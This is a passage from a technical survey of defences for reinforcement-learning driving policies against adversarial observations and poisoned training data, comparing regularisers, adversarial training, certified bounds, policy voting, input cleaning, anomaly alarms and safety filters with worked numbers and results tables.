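| Certified action bounds | The rule for choosing an action | A limit on the loss from one decision, if the Q-network is right | More caution as the assumed budget grows |
| Voting among policies | How training uses the data | One decision survives a fixed number of false recordings | Each policy learns from less data |
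| Input cleaning | The observation | Usually nothing | Delayed or distorted information |
| Alarms and safety filters | What happens around the policy | Depends on having trustworthy data | False alarms and needless braking |

### Penalising changes in the action

Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that an attack can do only limited damage if it can't shift the policy's action probabilities very far. Their state-adversarial regulariser adds this shift to the training objective as a penalty. For a PPO policy with mean action $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the penalty is

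$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_s \max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)} \big(\mu(\hat{s})-\mu(s)\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(\hat{s})-\mu(s)\big)$$

For each state $s$ in a training drive, the algorithm searches the allowed false states $B(s)$ for the one that changes the policy's action most. It then adjusts the network to reduce a penalty on that change. Suppose a car should brake at 2.0 metres per second squared, the worst false state reduces this to 1.4, and the policy's standard deviation is 0.3. The penalty is ½ × 0.6² / 0.3² = 2. Halving the change cuts the penalty to 0.5.

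A Q-network needs a different penalty because only its top action matters:

$$\max\Big\{\max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)}\ \max_{a\neq a^*}\big[Q(\hat{s},a)-Q(\hat{s},a^*)\big],\ -c\Big\}$$

Here $a^*$ is the action the network chooses in the true state, and $c$ is a small margin. If $a^*$ is "wait" and some false state puts "go" 0.3 ahead of it, the penalty is 0.3. The penalty no longer affects training once "wait" leads by $c$ in every allowed false state.

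No useful policy can satisfy this everywhere. A car that turns when the van is far away and waits when it is close must switch at some distance, and near that distance a tiny change reverses the decision. Training can at best move the switch to a distance where both actions are about equally good. A large budget makes this harder because it covers distances that call for different actions.

Zhang and colleagues tested the penalty against five attacks on simulated robots. The table gives the average return without an attack and under the most damaging one. In "simple adversarial training", an attacker altered the observations in half of the training steps.

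| Robot | PPO, clean | PPO, attacked | Simple adversarial training, clean | Simple adversarial training, attacked | Regularised, clean | Regularised, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 734 | 174 | 42 | 3,523 | 1,403 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 914 | −11 | −12 | 4,912 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 884 | 234 | 98 | 6,624 | 6,074 |

The regulariser helped in all three tasks, but the Hopper agent still lost 60% of its return under attack. In the Atari game Pong, a regularised Q-network kept the maximum score of 21 under the PGD attack that cut an ordinary Q-network's score to −21.

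Searching for the worst false state slows training but adds no computation in the car. A larger drawback can be worse performance when there is no attack. Fan, Jiang and colleagues attacked three regularised versions of their safe-RL policies with the method they built from recordings of safe behaviour. The best version reduced violations on CarCircle from 96.8 steps per episode to 0.8. On DroneRun, however, regularisation lowered the return without an attack from 1,137 to 553, and one version performed so badly without an attack that the team excluded it.

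The penalty also treats each step separately. Luu and colleagues point out that such regularisers ignore how the environment changes over time, so a stronger attack, such as one that learns to plan ahead, can still defeat them.

### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training lets the policy practise under attack. In its usual form it is a zero-sum game, in which the attacker gains exactly what the driver loses:

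$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

The driver chooses a policy $\pi$ to maximise the return, and the attacker chooses a rule $\nu$ for altering observations to minimise it.

Adversarial training comes from image classification, where an altered picture of a stop sign still has a correct label to learn from, but RL has no such label. An attack changes where the car goes, and a strong one may prevent a policy early in training from ever completing a turn, so the policy has no successful turns to learn from. This may explain the collapse of simple adversarial training shown in the table above.

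A policy can also end up resisting only the attacks it was trained on. In tests by Fan, Jiang and colleagues on CarCircle, training with attacks or random noise cut violations under random noise from 48 steps per episode to between 0.1 and 15. Under the team's own attack, the same policies still committed 65 to 72 violations, compared with 97 for the undefended policy. On DroneRun the defence made matters worse, with 108 to 259 violations compared with 66 for the undefended policy.

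In 2021, Zhang and colleagues replaced the fixed attack with an attacker that keeps learning. Training alternates between improving the attacker and improving the policy, each against the current version of the other. Luu and colleagues note that training the attacker requires extra experience and computation, and that running such attacks on a physical machine during training could be dangerous.

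Training a policy against an attacker in a zero-sum game can also make it needlessly cautious. Suppose the reward is 1 for turning into a genuine gap, −8 for turning into a false one, and 0.5 for waiting. If a share $p$ of the apparent gaps are false, turning earns $1 - 9p$ on average, which beats waiting when $p$ is below 5.6%. An attacker who can interfere at every step may make nearly every apparent gap false during training, so the policy learns to wait. If only 1% of apparent gaps are false on the road, that policy earns 0.5 per apparent gap, while turning would earn 0.91 on average.

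The reversed reward adds to the problem because it also credits the attacker for delaying the car, so the policy may spend much of its training on harmless delays. Wei and colleagues designed their defence to avoid both problems.

### Training for a few critical moments

Wei and colleagues call their method CARRL, a name Everett and colleagues had already used for an unrelated method based on certified bounds. In Wei and colleagues' game, the driver's reward still covers speed and collisions, but the attacker earns a reward only for collisions. The attacker works like the earlier attackers at the simulated left turn and can alter at most 5 of the 30 observations in an episode.

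Because the attacker can make at most five changes per episode, few of the steps available for training are attacked. If episodes run to the full 30 steps and the attacker uses all five changes, a sixth of the steps are attacked, and a random training batch of 64 would contain about 11 of them. Wei and colleagues therefore store clean and attacked steps separately and draw half of each batch from each store, so every batch contains 32 attacked steps.

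They also limit how much an attack may change the policy's output:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{attacked steps}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid o+\delta)\big)\Big] \le 0.1$$

If the spread of the actions stays the same, a divergence of 0.1 means the mean action has shifted by about 0.45 standard deviations. A penalty weight rises while the average divergence is above the limit and falls while it is below. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' regulariser, which searches for the worst change at every state, this limit covers only the changes the attacker actually made. Training alternates between the driver, which uses SAC, and the attacker, which uses PPO.

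The team tested the methods on the SUMO left turn used in the earlier attacks. They trained each method with five random seeds and ran 500 episodes per seed. The baselines included SAC with a safety constraint and DARRL, a method trained against continuous attacks.

| Policy | Collisions, no attack | Budget 0.03 | Budget 0.05 | Budget 0.07 | Clean speed, m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0% | 82.2% | 87.3% | 90.0% | 12.97 |
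| SAC | 10.8% | 56.7% | 87.0% | 90.8% | 12.81 |
| TD3 | 12.7% | 57.7% | 82.5% | 89.5% | 12.76 |
| SAC with safety constraint | 3.7% | 31.8% | 50.5% | 61.3% | 12.68 |
| FNI-RL | 0% | 56.3% | 76.7% | 87.3% | 12.62 |
| DARRL | 18.3% | 51.8% | 57.8% | 65.2% | 12.73 |
| Wei and colleagues | 0% | 3.67% | 4.40% | 38.67% | 10.98 |

The 3.67% is the paper's headline result. The "46.1% reduction" reported with it is the difference in percentage points from the best baseline at a budget of 0.05. At 0.03, the difference is 28.2 points. The defence also generalised to lighter and heavier traffic. In heavy traffic, the policy completed nearly every turn at a budget of 0.03 and more than half at 0.07.

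The defence slowed the car even without an attack, to an average of 10.98 metres per second, 15% less than the PPO car. The defended car still finished the turn in every clean episode, so it did not avoid crashes by standing still, but slower driving may account for part of the protection. On a different task, Fan, Jiang and colleagues found that policies that happened to drive more slowly committed no violations at budgets up to 0.10, although that task had a speed limit, so a slower car had more room for error. Testing an ordinary policy held to 11 metres per second at the junction would help to separate the effect of lower speed from that of the defence itself. Wei and colleagues do not report such a test, or one that removes the separate stores or the limit on policy change to measure what each contributes.

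They did test a continuous attack by removing the cap on the number of changes. For comparison, they trained a second version of their policy against a continuous attacker. The original version's collision rate was 26.83 lower than the second's, but its success rate was also 6.5 lower. If both figures are percentage points, like the paper's other comparisons, the original version's share of episodes with neither a crash nor a completed turn was about 33 points higher. Under continuous attack, it apparently avoided many crashes by failing to complete the turn in time.

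These results also complicate the argument about caution, because the policy trained against rare attacks was the cautious one at this junction. Wei and colleagues describe the two policies trained under continuous attack as too aggressive, and attribute this to a lack of clean experience. DARRL drove faster than their own policy and crashed in 18.3% of clean episodes.

### Attacks that leave the task solvable

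Limiting the number of changes an attacker can make is one way to keep it from ruining training. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts the strength of each change. In the paper's example, a robot in an open field can recover from a badly distorted observation, but the same distortion on a narrow bridge makes it fall. If the bridge is the only route, the robot learns nothing useful from training with that distortion.

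Their attacker must leave a fixed share $\alpha$ of what is at stake within reach. If $Q$ is the best return available without an attack and $Q_{\text{worst}}$ the best available under the strongest attack, the attack must allow a return of at least

$$Q_{\text{worst}} + \alpha\,(Q - Q_{\text{worst}})$$

With $\alpha = 0.6$, $Q = 10$ and $Q_{\text{worst}} = 2$, the policy must still be able to achieve a return of at least 6.8. A neural network estimates the return for 40 possible attack strengths, and the algorithm finds the largest strength for which the estimate is at least 6.8. It then picks a strength at random, usually below that limit but occasionally much higher.

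$\alpha$ also determines how much ordinary performance the policy will give up for safety. Suppose one route gives a reward of 10 normally and 2 under the worst attack, while a safer one gives 8 and 6. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the weighted values are 6.8 and 7.2, so the policy learns the safer route. With $\alpha = 0.8$, they are 8.4 and 7.6, so it keeps the riskier one.

Schott and colleagues took a trained SAC policy for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and trained it further under attack. Policies trained against a single attack strength resisted that strength but did less well against much weaker or stronger attacks. Training against random strengths gave broader protection. Training against reward-preserving attacks with $\alpha = 0.6$ did better than both across the range and kept a higher return when the policy was not attacked. These results come from only one robot and three training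 seeds, but they are a reason to try the method on a driving task, where a busy junction could take the place of the bridge.

### Bounds that hold for every allowed change

Adversarial training protects against the attacks it happens to find. Certified methods calculate what any change within the budget could do. The method by Everett and colleagues leaves a trained Q-network as it is and changes how the controller picks an action:

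$$a = \arg\max_{a}\ \min_{s\in B(o)} Q(s,a)$$

The controller picks the action with the best worst-case value across all the true states that could have produced the observation $o$. Suppose "go" has a value of 3.0 but could be as low as −4.0, while "wait" has a value of 2.0 and could be no lower than 1.6. An ordinary controller would go because 3.0 is the higher value, but this one waits because 1.6 is the better worst case.

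The method uses the faster layer-by-layer bounds described earlier instead of computing the exact minimum. Each unit in the network outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. If a unit's input range lies entirely on one side of zero, the method represents the unit exactly. If the input $z$ could be anywhere from −1 to 3, the method bounds the unit's output between two straight lines, $0.75z$ and $0.75z + 0.75$. At $z = -1$, the lower line gives −0.75, although the true output is 0. Such gaps accumulate, so the final bound is lower than the exact minimum.

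The controller also gets a certificate. If $Q_u$ and $Q_l$ are the upper and lower bounds, the loss from not knowing the true state is at most

$$\max_{a'} Q_u(o,a') - Q_l(o,a)$$

If the upper bounds in the example are 3.4 for "go" and 2.3 for "wait", waiting is worse than the best action by at most 3.4 − 1.6 = 1.8. That figure depends on the Q-network being right, so the method can certify a bad choice if the network overvalues a dangerous action. The certificate also covers only one decision at a time, and the network's estimates of what follows assume undisturbed driving.

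The method needed little computing time on a small network with two layers of 64 units. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an earlier version of this work, one pass with bounds took about 2 milliseconds, compared with 1 for an ordinary pass. A full decision took about 20 milliseconds because the software ran the network separately for each of 11 actions. As the assumed budget grew, the simulated robot kept further away from an obstacle even when it observed the obstacle perfectly.

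Everett and colleagues suggest setting the budget for ordinary sensor noise at two standard deviations, to cover the error with 95% confidence. That holds for a single input, but if six inputs have independent errors, all six stay within two standard deviations only about 76% of the time. A developer who wants 95% confidence for all six together needs wider limits.

### Guarantees against poisoned data

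Bounds on a finished network do not account for how it was trained, so they would certify a backdoored policy as readily as a clean one. A vote among several policies can guarantee that a small number of false recordings will not change a decision. The developer divides the recordings into 50 separate groups, trains one policy on each, and lets the car take the action with the most votes. A false recording can affect only the policy trained on its group. If 35 policies vote to wait and 15 to go, an attacker would have to change 10 votes to produce a tie, so no set of nine false recordings can reverse the decision.

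An attacker who controls 5% of a million recordings has 50,000, far more than nine and enough to reach every group. Each policy also learns from only 2% of the data. If the dataset contains ten recordings of a stationary fire engine, at least 40 of the 50 policies are trained without any of them.

The vote suits policies trained on stored recordings, as in behaviour cloning and offline RL. It offers much less protection against a corrupted simulator, because all 50 policies would learn from the same false rewards. The repairs for corrupted demonstrations described earlier are also limited by the shortage of data in rare situations. Demontis and colleagues report that further training on clean data has not been a sufficient remedy for backdoors.

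### Cleaning the input

Some defences try to remove the attacker's change before the observation reaches the policy. Luu and colleagues show that, for a sufficiently smooth policy, the lost return is at most a constant times

$$\max_{s}\max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)} \big\| T_{\text{train}}(s) - T_{\text{drive}}(\hat{s}) \big\|$$

where $T_{\text{train}}$ and $T_{\text{drive}}$ are the transformations of the input in training and in use. One way to make this small is to train a denoiser that reconstructs the original observation. Another is to map similar observations to the same value, both in training and afterwards. Rounding does this, but an observation close to the boundary between two values can still jump a whole step after a tiny change.

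*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) benchmarks such transformations when they are added to policies that have already been trained. It covers 192 combinations of policy, attack and defence on a lunar-landing game and a simulated motorway, with 600 episodes for each combination. A score of 1 means that the average return over attack budgets from 0 to 0.05 equals the undefended policy's return without an attack. The table gives the scores for SAC policies under PGD.

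| Defence | Lunar lander | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.590 | 1.004 |
| Average of last three observations | 0.752 | 0.530 |
| Median of last five observations | 0.656 | 0.546 |
| Added random noise | 0.556 | 1.003 |
| Rounding to 16 levels | 0.346 | 0.979 |
| Clipping of unusual values | −0.846 | 0.302 |
| Replacement of suspicious observations | −0.634 | 0.170 |

The paper's abstract describes averaging over time as consistently strong. It was the best of these defences on the lunar lander, but on the motorway it roughly halved the score of a policy that the attack had not harmed. A likely reason is that the average lags behind the current state. If a car closes on another at 10 metres per second and its policy chooses an action twice a second, the average of the last three distances is 5 metres too long, which is an error an attacker might want to introduce.

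Results also differed by algorithm. Without a defence, the Q-network's motorway score never fell below 0.969. PPO scored exactly 1.000 in all 21 motorway combinations shown, but this is weak evidence of robustness because a policy that always chose the same action could get the same score. The benchmark reports returns but not collision rates, so its motorway scores don't show that the cars were safe.

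The attacks in RoAd-RL also do not account for the defence. An attacker who knew about the averaging could apply the same false change for three steps in a row, and averaging would then not reduce it.

### Alarms and sensors that disagree

An anomaly detector looks for signs of tampering without changing the observation. One detector in the survey by Demontis and colleagues predicts the next camera frame and compares the action the policy would choose for the predicted frame with the action it chooses for the real one. Another groups normal driving steps into clusters and flags any step that lies far from all of them.

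A car with several sensors can also compare their readings. Demontis and colleagues recommend researching such checks, preferably using sensors the car already has. Suppose the camera's distance estimates have a standard deviation of 3 metres and the radar's have one of 0.5 metres. The difference between them then has a standard deviation of about 3.04 metres. If the camera puts the van at 60 metres and the radar puts it at 45, the gap is almost five standard deviations and should raise an alarm.

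With an alarm set at three standard deviations, an attacker can still shift the camera's estimate by several metres without triggering it. Ordinary noise would exceed the threshold in 0.27% of checks, which at ten checks per second means about 97 false alarms an hour if the errors are independent. Requiring three consecutive checks to exceed the threshold would almost eliminate false alarms, but would miss an attacker who altered only two observations in a row. The attacks at the simulated left turn needed only two or three changes per episode.

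The car also needs to respond safely to an alarm. Braking hard on a motorway could cause the crash the attacker wanted. Demontis and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how quickly a detector responds, how well the car recovers, and what effect safe stops have on other traffic, as well as counting false and missed alarms.

### A filter that can override the policy

A safety filter checks each action before the car carries it out. A simple one brakes whenever an obstacle is closer than the stopping distance, which was 14.5 metres at 13 metres per second in the earlier check for avoidable crashes. If the policy chooses to continue at that speed towards a stationary car 13 metres ahead, the filter overrides it and brakes.

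If an attacker makes the stationary car appear to be 16 metres away, a filter that reads the same altered list as the policy will apply its rule correctly, find enough room and allow the action. A filter with its own radar would still measure 13 metres and brake.

If a filter with independent data blocked 99% of the dangerous actions that caused a 96% collision rate, the rate would fall to about 1%. If the attack fooled both the policy and the filter, the rate could stay near 96%. The software and network that carry the data also have to be independent, since an attacker with access to both data streams could alter them so that they still agreed.

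The MetaDrive experiment by Fan, Jiang and colleagues provides a little evidence. The controller they attacked included a filter on its speed, and by the paper's definition the attack altered the input to the whole controller, including the filter. The car still broke the speed limit. They didn't run the attack with the filter removed or with a filter that received the true speed, so we can't tell how much the filter helped.

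A developer could widen the filter's margin to allow for false data. If an attacker can shift a measured distance by 5 metres, the filter would have to brake at 19.5 metres instead of 14.5, and it would interrupt normal driving more often. An attacker could also exploit the filter by reporting an obstacle that isn't there, making the car brake in front of fast traffic.

### Judging a defence

The studies in this section tested their defences in very different ways.

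| Study | Does the attack account for the defence? | Budgets | Outcome measured | New situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (2020) | Yes | One per task in the main tests | Return | None |
| Fan, Jiang and colleagues | Yes, the attacker retrains its models for each policy | Three | Safety violations and return | None |
| Wei and colleagues | Partly | Three | Collisions, completed turns and speed | Other traffic densities |
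| Mohan and colleagues | No | Five, averaged | Return | None |

The first column matters most, because a defence can easily stop an attack designed for a different policy. Everett and colleagues' test attacker, for instance, is designed as if the controller still took the action with the highest ordinary Q-value. Wei and colleagues compute the attacker's changes on the defended policy, but they don't describe training a new attacker from scratch after finishing the defence. The runner in Gleave and colleagues' simulated game failed when it was tested against such a new attacker, and the cars retrained against the VCAT attacker haven't been tested this way.

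Testing a defence at a single attack budget, or averaging its results over several, can hide a sudden failure. The collision rate for Wei and colleagues' defence barely changed between budgets of 0.03 and 0.05, then rose almost ninefold at 0.07. With the 200-metre scaling assumed earlier, the defence coped with errors of 10 metres but failed in more than a third of turns at 14 metres. An engineer can compare these distances with the sensor errors an attacker could cause in practice.

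The tests should be closed-loop and count completed journeys as well as collisions, as in the fair comparison with perception models. They should also report speed when there is no attack, because a cautious defence can slow the car without causing any failed turns.

Finally, tests should vary the driving situation as well as the attack. Wei and colleagues varied the traffic at one junction. A stronger test would put the same trained policy at a roundabout, a motorway merge or a junction with a different layout, then train a new attacker there.
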